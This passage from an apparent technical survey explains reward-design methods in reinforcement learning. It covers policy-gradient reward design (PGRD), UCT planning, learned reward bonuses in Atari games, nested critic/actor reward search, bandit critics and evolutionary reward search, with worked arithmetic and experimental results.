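The vector z, the *eligibility trace*, records which changes to θ would have made the agent's recent actions more likely. The trace decay β (0 ≤ β < 1) makes older actions count for less. When objective reward arrives, θ moves in the direction of z with step size α. The term λθ pulls the parameters towards zero so that they can't grow without limit. The agent uses the guiding reward only for planning, and the updates use only objective reward.

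These updates come from an older algorithm, OLPOMDP, which Bartlett and Baxter introduced in *Stochastic Optimisation of Controlled Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* to find local maxima of the average reward while an agent runs. *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver, 2001) describes the trade-off in choosing β. The systematic error of the estimated gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − β, but the estimate's variance grows in proportion to 1/(1 − β)². Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the systematic error about tenfold and makes the variance a hundred times larger. The estimate can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, because any direction within 90° of the true gradient improves the average reward if the steps are small enough.

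### One update, with and without planning

Consider an agent with planning depth 0 and two actions. The guiding reward has one parameter for each action, θ = (0, 0), so both actions have a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. Let τ = 1, α = 0.1, β = 0 and λ = 0. The agent takes the first action and earns an objective reward of 1.

The gradient of the first action's score is (1, 0), because the score is simply the first parameter. The average gradient over both actions is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). The trace is the difference, (0.5, −0.5), and the parameters move by 0.1 × 1 × (0.5, −0.5) to (0.05, −0.05). The new probability of the first action is

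```
exp(0.05) / [ exp(0.05) + exp(−0.05) ]  ≈  0.525
```

The agent is now slightly more likely to repeat the rewarded action. If the action had earned nothing, the parameters would have stayed at zero. With β = 0, a reward counts only towards the action just before it. With β = 0.9, a worm that the bird eats six steps after a good turn still strengthens that turn, at 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of full weight.

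At depth 1, the agent also considers where its actions lead. Suppose that under the model the first action leads to situation x with probability 0.8 and to y with probability 0.2, and that the second action has these probabilities the other way round. To keep the arithmetic short, let x and y each offer only one action, with reward parameters θ_x and θ_y. With γ = 0.95, the scores are

```
Q_1(first)   =  θ₁ + 0.95 (0.8 θ_x + 0.2 θ_y)  =  θ₁ + 0.76 θ_x + 0.19 θ_y
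Q_1(second)  =  θ₂ + 0.95 (0.2 θ_x + 0.8 θ_y)  =  θ₂ + 0.19 θ_x + 0.76 θ_y
```

All four parameters start at zero, and the agent again takes the first action and earns 1. The average gradient is 0.5 for θ₁ and θ₂, and 0.475 for θ_x and θ_y. Subtracting it from the first action's gradient and multiplying by 0.1 gives these changes:

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ_x | θ_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
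| Depth 1 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.0285 | −0.0285 |

The probability of the first action rises to about 0.533. The agent also raises its reward for being in x, because its transition model links the successful action to x. The higher reward will affect other plans that pass through x, so a single experience can change behaviour in places the agent has not yet been. If both actions had led to x and y with equal probability, the last two changes would have been zero, and the update would have been the same as at depth 0. If the model had swapped the two destinations, the agent would have raised its reward for y instead, and only further objective reward from the real world could have corrected the mistake.

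### What the theorems guarantee

Sorg and colleagues proved that PGRD converges, by extending Bartlett and Baxter's proof for OLPOMDP. The theorem requires:

- finite sets of states, actions, observations and memory contents, and a model that doesn't change
- a long-run distribution over situations that is the same wherever the agent starts, for every θ
- a run that never reaches a θ at which the policy has no gradient
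- a positive λ
- step sizes that add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do.

The condition on the long-run distribution fails, for example, if the agent can permanently lock itself into one of two rooms. When the conditions hold, θ settles where the estimated gradient and the pull towards zero balance. This point is typically near a local optimum, where no small change to the reward would help, though a very different reward might still be much better.

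The experiments don't meet these conditions. Sorg and colleagues set λ to 0, kept the step size constant, and in two of the four experiments let the agent learn its model as it went. Some of their rewards also depend on the number of steps since the last visit to a square, which has no upper limit, so the memory isn't finite. The theorem makes it plausible that the method works, but the evidence comes from the experiments.

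The older algorithm had mixed results. In a world with three states, Baxter and colleagues found that updating after every step was about ten times slower than collecting many steps into one accurate gradient and then searching along it. When they trained a controller to steer a puck to a target, updating after every step did not reliably find a good local optimum. PGRD also updates after every step, which allows it to work within one lifetime.

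Another theorem concerns which policies a planning agent can express. Take any table of action scores C(o, a) that a depth-0 agent might use, and set the reward to

```
R(o, a)  =  C(o, a)  −  γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) max_b C(o′, b)
```

An agent that plans without a depth limit then ends up with exactly the scores C, because the reward subtracts in advance what planning will add. This works for every model T, however wrong. So if the reward has a separate entry for every observation and action, planning rules out no policy, and for any error in the model, some reward makes up for it. In an even simpler case from Sorg, the reward is 0 for the action the designer wants in each state and −1 for all others, and an agent that takes the highest-scoring action will follow the designer's policy under any model. Rewards like these are policies written in another form. They show what is possible with enough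 parameters, but not that gradient ascent will find one or that such a reward is a sensible way to use a planner.

### Four experiments

Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD three times in the bird's grid and once on the acrobot. In this version of the grid, each move fails with probability 0.1 and sends the bird in a random direction. The bird receives an objective reward of 1 as soon as it eats a worm, so a bird that plans to depth 6 can take every worm into account and cannot benefit from a different reward function.

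| World | Planner's model | Guiding reward | Runs per curve | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, worm always visible | learned, becomes accurate | table of 324 entries, or 4 features | 130 | 5,000 |
| Grid, worm always visible | fixed and wrong | table of 324 entries | 36 | 50,000 |
| Grid, worm visible only from its own square | learned, stays wrong | 4 features | 260 | 5,000 |
| Acrobot | perfect | 13 features | 80 | 50,000 |

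In each case, the baseline is the same agent with a step size of zero, which plans just as far but never changes its reward. The guiding reward starts equal to the objective reward, except in the case with the fixed wrong model.

When the worm is always visible, the agent learns its model by counting how often each action led to each outcome, and the model becomes quite accurate within about 1,500 steps. At every planning depth below 6, agents that adapted their reward did significantly better than agents that didn't. Both groups learned the same model, so the difference came from the reward. With the full reward table, agents at all depths approached the best possible result. An exhaustive search over that table would have been infeasible, since even two possible values per entry give about 3 × 10⁹⁷ candidates.

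The four-feature reward consists of the objective reward, a constant, a bonus for squares the bird has not visited lately, and a similar bonus for actions it has not taken lately in its current square. At depths 3 to 5, birds with this reward reached the best possible result sooner than birds with the table. At depths 0 to 2 they never reached it, and at depth 0 they did poorly. The features can reward visits to neglected squares, but a bird needs a planner to find its way to them.

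The bird with the wrong model plans as if there were no walls between the corridors. Sorg and colleagues started its reward at small random numbers, because starting from the objective reward led to very bad exploration. All the birds eventually reached the best possible result, as the theorem on policies suggests they could, but they took more than ten times as long to learn as birds with a correct model. Deeper planning slowed learning further, and the bird at depth 0, which ignores the model, learned fastest. With a learned model, by contrast, every additional step of planning helped.

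The bird that sees the worm only from the worm's own square learns the same misleading model as the trapped bird in the exhaustive search. Without reward adaptation, the birds that planned did worse than the bird at depth 0, which did not plan. With adaptation, birds improved at every depth, only a little at depth 0 and much more at greater depths. Sorg also tried a table reward, which did badly because it contained no information about where the bird had been.

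On the acrobot, the agent earns an objective reward of 1 each time it swings the tip one arm's length above the fixed joint, after which the arm returns to rest. The 13 features include the objective reward, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the height of the tip. Even with a perfect model, agents can't plan far enough ahead to find the best action. Agents that adapted their reward did better than agents that didn't, and among those that adapted it, a planner at depth 6 beat an agent at depth 0.

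Two things weaken these results as a demonstration of learning in one lifetime. First, Sorg and colleagues chose the best step size and trace decay separately for each depth, from a wide range of α and six values of β, so finding good settings took many lifetimes even though improving the reward took only one. Second, PGRD has no deliberate way of exploring. As Sorg points out, it follows its current policy, which is random if the goal lies beyond the planning depth and the agent starts from the objective reward. Random movement soon finds a worm in the grid, but in a larger world it might not, and then there would be no objective reward to learn from.

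### Where the method needs a model

The best-known algorithm for reward search by gradient works through a planner, which raises the question of whether such a search requires an explicit model. The experiments allow a more precise answer.

The update needs no model. Baxter and colleagues stress that their gradient estimate requires neither the transition probabilities nor knowledge of the hidden state. The agent only has to know how the probability of its chosen action changes with its parameters. In PGRD the planner determines that probability, so the agent needs T to compute both the plan and its gradient. But the agent can learn T from experience, and PGRD can improve the reward even when T is wrong. At depth 0, PGRD does not use T and is the same algorithm as OLPOMDP with a soft-max policy.

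The method therefore does not need an explicit model, but the model-free version loses most of what makes reward search distinctive. At depth 0, the guiding reward is just a score for each action, so adjusting it is ordinary policy learning. A guiding reward differs from a policy when something else, such as a planner or a learning algorithm, turns it into behaviour. An agent that learns by trial and error can turn a reward into behaviour without a model, but the designer then needs a gradient through the learning process, which researchers later worked out how to compute.

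Learning a model by counting, as the bird does, works in a grid with a few dozen states but not when every observation is a new image. Exact planning also takes a lot of computation, because a tree listing every possible outcome of every action grows with the number of states and exponentially with depth. To apply PGRD to larger problems, Sorg and colleagues had to replace the planner.

### Planning from simulated futures

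*Monte Carlo tree search* estimates the value of actions from a sample of simulated futures and doesn't work through all of them. UCT, one of its best-known forms, simulates N paths of H steps each from the current state. For each action a in state s at depth d of the path, it keeps an average return Q(s, a, d) and a count of how often it has tried the action there. While simulating, it chooses the action with the highest value of

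```
Q(s, a, d)  +  c √( log(visits to s at depth d) / tries of a there )
```

The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which is large for actions that UCT has rarely tried. UCT therefore divides its simulations between promising actions and rarely tried ones. When the simulations are finished, each available action's average at the current state is its score. UCT requires only a program that produces a possible next state from a state and an action, not a list of transition probabilities.

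Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, extended PGRD to this planner. The gradient of an action's score is an average over the simulated paths that begin with that action:

```
∇Q(s, a, 0)  =  average over paths of   Σ_k γ^k ∇R(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1}; θ)
```

This formula leaves out the guiding reward's influence on which paths UCT simulates. Sorg and colleagues justify this by noting that the effect disappears as the number of paths grows without limit. With a hundred paths, the gradient is an approximation, and they give no convergence theorem for it. They do give one for Sparse Sampling, a planner that samples a fixed number of outcomes for every action. Its sample doesn't depend on the reward, so there is no such influence to leave out.

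Sorg and colleagues also considered whether shaping rewards would do just as well. Chess programs and other planners commonly make up for limited depth by adding a *leaf value*, an estimate of what the agent could still earn, at the end of each path. The paper includes a proof that this is equivalent to shaping. If the leaf value L(s) serves as the potential, the shaping rewards along a path of H steps add up to γ^H L(s_H) − L(s_0). The term L(s_0) is the same for every path from the current state, so it doesn't affect the planner's choice.

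Shaping therefore gives the same total to any two paths that begin and end in the same states, whereas an unrestricted reward can give them different totals. This extra freedom doesn't help an agent whose only limit is planning depth, because the right leaf values correct that limit perfectly. In the grid with an accurate model and exact planning, a shaping reward would have been enough if the designer had known the leaf values. Planners that sample also make errors in the middle of their paths. For instance, UCT's early simulations include many bad actions, which lower the average returns of the good moves that came before them.

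Sorg and colleagues used PGRD to adjust both unrestricted rewards and rewards equivalent to leaf values in random five-by-five mazes with eight pits, each of which returns the agent to the start. The agents learned their models by counting. With UCT, 100 simulated paths per decision and 50 runs per curve, unrestricted rewards came close to the best possible behaviour at every depth tested, up to 15 steps. Rewards equivalent to leaf values did worse, and they did worse at depth 15 than at depth 5. Unrestricted rewards also did better with Sparse Sampling, in 100 runs per curve. Sorg and colleagues chose the maze because pits are especially damaging to sampled plans, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks. The results do show that a searched reward can outperform the best shaping reward found by the same method. Sorg's dissertation extends the comparison to the board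 game Othello, with mixed results.

### Atari games and learned features

By 2016, PGRD had worked mostly on small problems, using weighted sums of hand-designed features. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) removed these restrictions by using a neural network to compute part of the reward. They tested it on 25 Atari 2600 games.

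The network takes the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and produces a bonus for every possible action. The guiding reward is this bonus plus the objective reward, which is the change in the game's score. UCT plans with the sum, using 100 simulated paths of 100 frames each. The agent picks a new action every four frames, so it looks 25 decisions ahead. The game emulator serves as the model, and UCT can run it forward from the current state any number of times. The agent learns only the network's parameters.

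With the original update, the network's parameters diverged because the gradient estimates varied too much. Guo and colleagues replaced r in the update with r − b, where b is a running average of recent objective reward. In the two-action example, if both actions always earn 1, the original rule still moves the parameters by (0.05, −0.05) or (−0.05, 0.05), depending on which action the agent took. These movements cancel out on average, so they only add noise. With b = 1, the parameters don't move. Guo and colleagues also updated the network's parameters only when the player lost a life or the game ended, rather than after every step.

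They trained on each game for up to 5,000 rounds or a million steps and then measured the average score over 20 further rounds. The learned bonus improved UCT significantly in 18 of the 25 games, by a factor of more than ten in four of them. Computing the bonus raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, however, so a fair comparison must give plain UCT more time too. Guo and colleagues ran it with either twice the depth or twice the number of paths, which took slightly longer than UCT with the bonus. In this table, the column for more planning gives the higher of these two scores, and the ratio compares it with the score for the learned bonus:

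| Game | Plain UCT | Learned bonus | More planning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star Gunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 | 25.05 |
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 | 7.39 |
| Amidar | 152 | 1,122 | 204 | 5.50 |
| Alien | 2,246 | 12,614 | 2,906 | 4.34 |
| Seaquest | 422 | 2,023 | 608 | 3.33 |
| Road Runner | 8,520 | 32,795 | 12,950 | 2.53 |
| Demon Attack | 5,696 | 121,472 | 72,968 | 1.66 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,928 | 10,312 | 6,259 | 1.65 |
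| Pooyan | 11,110 | 20,164 | 13,583 | 1.48 |
| Carnival | 3,824 | 5,610 | 3,827 | 1.47 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 | 1.45 |
| Wizard of Wor | 140,475 | 198,495 | 152,886 | 1.30 |
| Battle Zone | 8,550 | 17,450 | 13,800 | 1.26 |
| River Raid | 3,406 | 5,238 | 4,254 | 1.23 |
| Phoenix | 5,833 | 6,972 | 6,052 | 1.15 |
| Centipede | 4,450 | 3,987 | 4,076 | 0.98 |
| Assault | 1,477 | 1,490 | 1,550 | 0.96 |
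| Beam Rider | 2,907 | 2,794 | 2,940 | 0.95 |
| Berzerk | 467 | 460 | 506 | 0.91 |
| Bank Heist | 226 | 248 | 284 | 0.88 |
| Video Pinball | 702,639 | 736,454 | 845,280 | 0.87 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 | 0.85 |
| Up'n Down | 127,515 | 103,351 | 144,410 | 0.72 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 | 0.61 |
| Robotank | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.47 |

The learned bonus did better than planning further ahead in 15 of the 25 games. In Asterix, the bonus raised the score about fivefold, but planning further ahead raised it more than eightfold, so the bonus's gain is misleading without the second comparison.

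Most of the bonuses that Guo and colleagues examined steer the planner away from actions that lead to trouble later. In Q*Bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by falling off. The score doesn't change during the fall, which lasts many steps, so a planner may not detect the loss in time. The network learned to give a negative bonus to the hop over the edge. In Ms. Pacman, it gave a negative bonus to continuing towards an enemy and a positive one to turning away. UCT could have found these dangers without the bonus, but it would have needed more paths and greater depth.

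The equal-time comparison counts decision time but not training time. If each step involves one planned decision of 300 milliseconds, a million steps take about 83 hours for a single game. The objective reward during training also differed slightly from the game's score, because Guo and colleagues counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1. They left out games such as Pong and Boxing, where plain UCT already gets the highest possible score.

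These results are strong evidence that reward search can work outside toy worlds. The network had far more parameters than any exhaustive search could handle, it worked from raw images, and Guo and colleagues used one set of learning settings for all 25 games. However, the planner needed a perfect simulator that it could restart from any moment of play, at every decision and not only during training. A robot or a program dealing with people has no such simulator of its surroundings. In 2018, Zheng, Oh and Singh avoided that requirement by replacing the planner with an agent that learns its policy directly from experience.

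## Nested search under one computing budget

In the Atari games, Guo and colleagues counted the time per decision but not the training that produced the bonus. A designer with limited computing power has to fit both into the budget. The same computation could be used to plan further ahead under the objective reward, so a reward search is worthwhile only if it works better than that extra planning.

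Bratman and colleagues tested this in 2012 by putting the reward search inside the agent, so that time spent searching counts towards the time the agent takes to make each decision.

### Weak and strong mitigation

Let U(A, R) be the average objective reward per step that agent A earns under guiding reward R, let R_O be the objective reward, and let R* be the best reward in the designer's set. R* *weakly mitigates* the agent's limits if

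```
U(A, R*)  >  U(A, R_O)
```

Weak mitigation requires only that a better reward exists, however long it takes to find. Bratman and colleagues add that it can still be worthwhile in practice if the designer uses the reward for long enough to justify the effort of finding it.

*Strong mitigation* compares two kinds of agent under the same limit. Let A(d) be an ordinary agent with settings d, such as its planning depth, and let C + A(d) be the same agent with a reward search C running inside it. The search strongly mitigates the agent's limits at budget τ if

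```
   max      U( C + A(d) )    >      max      U( A(d) )
 d: time(C + A(d)) ≤ τ            d: time(A(d)) ≤ τ
```

Suppose an ordinary agent can plan eight steps ahead in 2 milliseconds, while an agent that also searches for rewards can plan only six steps ahead in that time. If these are the best settings for each agent within the time limit, strong mitigation means that the agent planning six steps ahead with the searched rewards earns more than the agent planning eight steps ahead with the objective reward. The average covers the whole run, so the time the searching agent spends acting on bad candidate rewards lowers its average.

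Whether searching for a reward function helps depends on τ. An ordinary agent with enough time to plan perfectly can't gain from a different reward function, and searching for one would only slow it down.

### A critic and an actor

Bratman and colleagues call their design nested optimal reward and control. It divides the agent into two parts. The *critic-agent* picks guiding rewards, and the *actor-agent* plans or learns under whatever reward it receives:

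```
for each time step
    critic observes the situation, the last action, the last objective reward
                    and the actor's internal state
    critic chooses a guiding reward R from the set 𝓡
    actor plans under R and chooses an action
    the action changes the state of the world
```

The critic receives the objective reward and tries to maximise it, while the actor tries to maximise only the guiding reward. The critic's learning is the outer loop of reward search and the actor's is the inner loop, but both run within a single lifetime.

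The critic is a reinforcement-learning agent. Its actions are guiding rewards, and its environment is the world and the actor together. Existing learning algorithms can therefore serve as critics, and Bratman and colleagues tried three kinds.

### A bandit over a finite set

If the set of candidates is small, the critic can treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and must divide a limited number of pulls between testing machines and playing the one that looks best. In the standard version, each pull gives a fair sample of that machine's payout and doesn't affect the other machines.

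Guiding rewards violate these assumptions in three ways. A candidate that sends the bird into an empty corridor leaves it far from food, which reduces the objective reward available to the next candidate. The objective reward from a single step is a poor estimate of a candidate's value, since a bird rewarded for systematic exploration may search for ten steps before it finds a worm. If the actor is still learning, the objective reward from every candidate changes as the actor improves.

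Holding one reward fixed for a while reduces all three problems. The starting position matters less over more steps, and the average objective reward gets closer to the candidate's long-run average. The number of steps this takes is the candidate's *mixing time*, which isn't available to the critic.

Talvitie and Singh, in *An Experts Algorithm for Transfer Learning*, show what happens when an algorithm switches too soon. They use a world with two states and two ready-made policies. The first policy earns 0.5 per step in state 1, and if it finds itself in state 2 it goes straight back. The second earns 1 per step in state 2, but from state 1 it moves there with a probability of only 0.1 per step and earns nothing while it waits. Over n steps from state 1, the second policy earns on average

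```
1  −  (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (0.1 n)
```

per step, which is 0 for one step, 0.35 for ten, 0.56 for twenty and 0.90 for a hundred. An algorithm has to stay with the second policy for at least 17 steps before it looks better than the first. Two standard bandit algorithms switched too often to find this out.

In each round, Talvitie and Singh's algorithm, AtEase, first runs every option for the same number of steps, however badly the option did before. It then runs the best scorer for several more stretches of the same length, and moves to the next best if the score in a stretch falls well below the earlier score. Each round uses longer stretches than the last, so that options that take longer to show results eventually get a fair test. In the two-state world, a slightly modified AtEase found the better policy quickly. On an ordinary bandit problem with ten options, it learned much more slowly than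 the standard algorithms because it kept giving bad options longer and longer trials.

Bratman and colleagues used AtEase with candidate rewards as the options. They use Talvitie and Singh's theorem to show that if every candidate has a finite mixing time, the nested agent will, with high probability, come close to the score of an actor that had the best candidate from the start. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in the best candidate's mixing time and a few other quantities, but it could still exceed the agent's lifetime. In their experiments, they also turned off the rule that drops a disappointing option, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply there.

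### A gradient, and a separate reward for each state

When rewards have continuous parameters, there are infinitely many of them, so a bandit can't try them all. The critic can then be PGRD, which adjusts the parameters by following a gradient. PGRD doesn't hold a reward fixed for long trials, but its eligibility trace serves a similar purpose by spreading credit over recent actions.

Both of these critics look for one reward to use everywhere. The third kind learns which reward to use in each state, by Q-learning with guiding rewards in place of actions:

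```
Q(s, R)  ←  (1 − α) Q(s, R)  +  α [ r_O + γ max_R′ Q(s′, R′) ]
```

Here r_O is the objective reward for the step. The critic could learn, for instance, to reward a taxi for reaching a passenger and then, once the passenger is aboard, for reaching the destination. Q-learning assumes that the same choice in the same state always has the same probable consequences. That holds if the critic can observe the full state and the actor always plans in the same way on a fixed model. If the actor is learning its model, the same guiding reward in the same state may produce different actions at different times.

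### Results in four small worlds

The first test used a foraging grid of five by three squares. Each corridor ends in an unlimited supply of food worth 0.01 per bite. One corridor also holds an item worth 1, which reappears at the end of another corridor after the agent eats it. A short-sighted agent can easily settle for the small bites, although it would need a hundred of them to match one large item.

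The guiding reward was the objective reward plus three weighted features. One feature favours places the agent has not visited lately, one favours actions it has seldom tried, and one measures the distance to the large item. The bandit critics chose each weight from −1, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 1, which gives 5³ = 125 candidates, while PGRD could use any weights.

With a planning depth of 5, every nested agent collected more objective reward over 20,000 steps than the ordinary agent. An agent that had the best reward function from the start collected even more. The nested agents' advantage shows only weak mitigation, because they used more time per decision. Bratman and colleagues varied the planning depth from 3 to 11 and plotted objective reward against computing time. Below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, a nested agent that plans less far ahead collects more objective reward than the ordinary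 agent. Above that, the ordinary agent collects more, and at depth 11 it acts optimally.

The distance feature makes this result less impressive, because it gives the nested agent a hint about where to go, while the ordinary agent must work this out by planning. Bratman and colleagues removed this weakness in the next two worlds by replacing the distance feature with a measure of how badly the actor's model has predicted each move. They also used a larger grid, added pits that send the agent back to the top row, and switched to UCT with depths of 5 to 35 and 50 to 1,000 simulated paths. One of these worlds also has dark rooms, where the agent can't tell its exact position, so its model is always wrong there.

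| World | Actor's planner | Successful critic | With a supplied model, nested agent ahead below | With a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small foraging | exact, 3 to 11 steps | AtEase, PGRD | 0.22 ms per decision | not reported |
| Larger foraging | UCT | AtEase, PGRD | 8 ms | nested agents ahead at every budget tested |
| Foraging with dark rooms | UCT | PGRD | 2 ms | nested agents ahead at every budget tested |
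| Taxi | TDPlanning | Q-learning | 4 ms | Q-learning critic did poorly |

In both of the larger foraging worlds, the nested agents had their largest advantage when the actor had to learn its model. Bratman and colleagues attribute part of this to the guiding rewards, which led the actor to explore neglected places and gather data its model lacked. An ordinary agent can't make up for missing data by planning longer on a poor model. All the actors that learned a model took a random action a tenth of the time, so the ordinary agent explored too.

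Taxi is a standard test in which the agent picks up a passenger at one of four places and delivers them to another. The objective reward is 1 for a correct delivery, −0.5 for a wrong one and −0.05 for any other step. The actor used TDPlanning, a relative of UCT that learns state values from simulated paths. The critic chose from 36 rewards: 25 for the taxi's position, 5 for the passenger's location, 5 for visiting or avoiding neglected places, and the objective reward itself. None of these is much use for a whole trip, and AtEase, which looks for a single best reward, did badly. The Q-learning critic succeeded by setting subgoals that a shallow planner could reach.

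When the actor had to learn its model in Taxi, the Q-learning critic failed. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the critic failed because the actor was changing, but they didn't test this explanation. The failure matters because an agent in an unfamiliar world usually has to learn both its reward and its model.

### Othello

All four worlds are tiny, so Bratman and colleagues also tested whether strong mitigation occurs in a larger one, the board game Othello. They used a 6 × 6 board and the standard 8 × 8 board, which has roughly 10²⁸ states. A win earns an objective reward of 1, a draw earns half that, and a loss earns nothing.

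The actor was UCT with 20 combinations of depth (5 to 25 moves) and number of simulated paths (50 to 500), and the critic was PGRD. The guiding reward has one weight per square, or 64 weights on the standard board. After each move, it equals the total weight of the squares with black pieces minus the total weight of the squares with white pieces. It has no separate term for winning. An exhaustive search with five levels per weight would have had to test about 5 × 10⁴⁴ candidates.

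Each agent played 12 trials of 30,000 games against the same opponent, a plain UCT player with a depth of 20 and 100 paths. The agent played white in six trials and black in the other six. The nested agent learned its reward during these games.

At a depth of 25 with 500 paths, the nested agent took nearly twice as long per decision as the ordinary agent with the same settings. When both agents had equal time, the nested agent still did better on both boards, even with fewer and shallower paths. Its results also varied less with the depth and number of paths. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the learned reward helps by giving a better estimate of positions at the end of a simulated path and by steering UCT towards more promising paths.

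This is good evidence against the charge that reward search works only in toy problems. In 2012, a search over 64 continuous weights paid for itself in a game far too large for exact planning, and the agent didn't need a fresh lifetime for every candidate. But the experiment has several limits:

- The opponent never changed. PGRD could have found weights that exploit this opponent's particular weaknesses, and Bratman and colleagues did not test the learned rewards against anyone else.
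- The reward is linear, so a piece on a given square counts the same whatever surrounds it. People also chose the features.
- The planner knew the rules of Othello exactly. A nested agent in an unfamiliar world would have to learn its model, as in the Taxi test that defeated the Q-learning critic.

The budget also limits the time per decision, but not how many decisions the agent makes over its lifetime. A full game of Othello has about 30 moves per player, so an agent makes about 900,000 decisions in 30,000 games. At a tenth of a second per decision, each trial takes about 25 hours. An agent that had to play well in its first hundred games might not benefit from a reward search.

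### Whether the ordinary agent had a fair chance

The ordinary agents in Othello plan every move from scratch and remember nothing between games, while the nested agents store what they have learned in the reward. Some of the nested agents' advantage may therefore come from learning in general rather than from learning a reward. A planner that used the same computation to learn position values or a policy from the objective reward might have done as well. Strong mitigation is defined relative to a family of ordinary agents, so it doesn't rule out this possibility. Sorg and colleagues compared rewards with learned leaf values in their mazes and found that unrestricted rewards did better, but they didn't count computing time.

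Guo, Singh and Lewis (2013), in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, provide some evidence on this point. They used a simulated computer network in which every router decides where to send the next data packet. The guiding reward had a separate weight for each packet destination and action, which is enough to express any routing policy based on them. Using the same features to learn a policy directly by policy gradient, without planning, was far slower than improving the reward with PGRD while planning with UCT. They point out that plain UCT has no place for a stored policy or value estimate, so its reward function is the natural place to store what the agent learns.

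They mainly study an agent that faces many tasks in a row, and so can spread the computation needed to find rewards across them. In their test world, a three-by-three grid, the agent finds food and repairs a shelter that keeps breaking. Each task puts a different value on eating and a different penalty on a broken shelter. The guiding reward adds a term, weighted by θ, for visiting places the agent has not been to lately. θ should be positive when eating matters most, so that the agent looks for food, and negative when the shelter matters most, so that the agent stays near it.

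After each task, the agent records the task's objective reward and the θ that PGRD reached. From these pairs it learns a *reward mapping*, which predicts a good starting θ for the next task. Guo and colleagues compared it with three other agents: one without a reward search, one that restarted the search for every task, and one that carried θ over unchanged. They ran 100 sequences of 200 tasks, with average task lengths of 50, 200 and 500 steps. The agent with the mapping did best at every length. Its lead over the restarting agent was proportionally largest for short tasks, where PGRD has little time to recover from a bad start. Carrying θ over unchanged was better than restarting for short tasks but worse for long ones.

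Guo and colleagues then counted computing time, as Bratman and colleagues had. The agent with the mapping performed best over the whole range they tested, up to about 4 milliseconds per decision. However, the grid is so small that planning far enough ahead would presumably have made the reward search unnecessary.

### Bandit critics for agents that learn without planning

Later work applied the bandit critic to agents that learn a policy directly, without an explicit model. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent for Atari games whose guiding reward is the game score plus a weighted bonus for novelty. For each episode, the bandit selects one of 32 pairs of bonus weight and discount factor. Its feedback is the game score alone, and it uses only recent episodes because older scores become misleading as the agent improves.

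An earlier version of the agent gathered the same amount of experience with every pair, whether or not the pair helped. With the bandit and some changes to the network and its training, Agent57 became the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games. The outer loop searches a very small set, since people had already designed the novelty bonus and the program only sets its size. But the loop adds little computation and needs no simulator that can return to an earlier state, and one network learns from the experience gathered under all the rewards.

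Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, used a bandit to divide a fixed training budget among whole reward functions, which a language model had written for simulated robots. Each candidate trains its own policy, so a bad candidate can't spoil the progress of a good one. The best-performing version of the bandit gives each candidate i a number

```
d_i √n_i
```

where n_i counts the blocks of training the candidate has had, and d_i starts at the same value for all. The next block goes to the candidate with the lowest number. If a candidate's average objective reward falls clearly behind the leader's, the algorithm doubles its d_i. From then on it gets about a quarter as many blocks as a candidate whose d_i has not changed, because n_i has to be four times smaller for the two numbers to match.

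With a budget of 15 ordinary training runs, this approach achieved 56% more objective reward on average than fully training one candidate after another. It also matched expert-written rewards while using up to eight times fewer graphics processors. When Zhang and colleagues tested as many as 96 candidates on one task with a four-legged walker, the bandit still selected an effective one.

These figures compare two ways of searching and don't test for strong mitigation. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on the objective reward alone, but only for one ordinary run, while the search had five to fifteen times as much training to divide among candidates. Their theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the whole problem either, because it assumes that one candidate has earned at least as much total objective reward as any other whenever all have had the same number of training blocks. A reward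 with which the agent learns slowly at first but performs best in the end breaks that assumption, and a search on a tight budget is most likely to abandon such a candidate.

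## Evolved rewards and internal reinforcers

A bandit divides training among existing candidate rewards. An evolutionary search also creates new candidates by altering and combining the best ones so far. It needs no gradient, so the reward can be a table, a neural network or a short program, and the search can treat the agent's learning as a black box.

### Evolution as the outer loop

Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe the basic genetic algorithm: start with a random population, measure each member's fitness, build a new population from the fitter ones, and repeat. Each round is a *generation*. Applied to rewards, the algorithm looks like this:

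```
start with a population of random rewards
for each generation
    for each reward R in the population
        score(R) = average objective reward of fresh agents that learn under R
    selection:       rewards with higher scores get more offspring
    recombination:   some offspring combine parts of two parents
    mutation:        offspring undergo small random changes
    the offspring become the next population
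return the best reward found
```

A reward in the Hungry-Thirsty world consists of four numbers. Suppose one parent is (−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5), the winner of the exhaustive search, and the other is (−0.3, −0.02, 0.4, 0.6). An offspring that takes its first two numbers from the winner and the rest from the other parent keeps the thirst penalty of 0.04, which matters most. Mutation might then change −0.05 to −0.048, which a coarse list of levels would not include.

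Evolution doesn't reduce the work of testing each candidate reward. A population of 50 rewards evolved over 65 generations needs 3,250 tests, about as many as the exhaustive search in Hungry-Thirsty. Evolution saves work only if later generations concentrate on better rewards, which requires similar rewards to have roughly similar fitness.

### Innate goals in an artificial world

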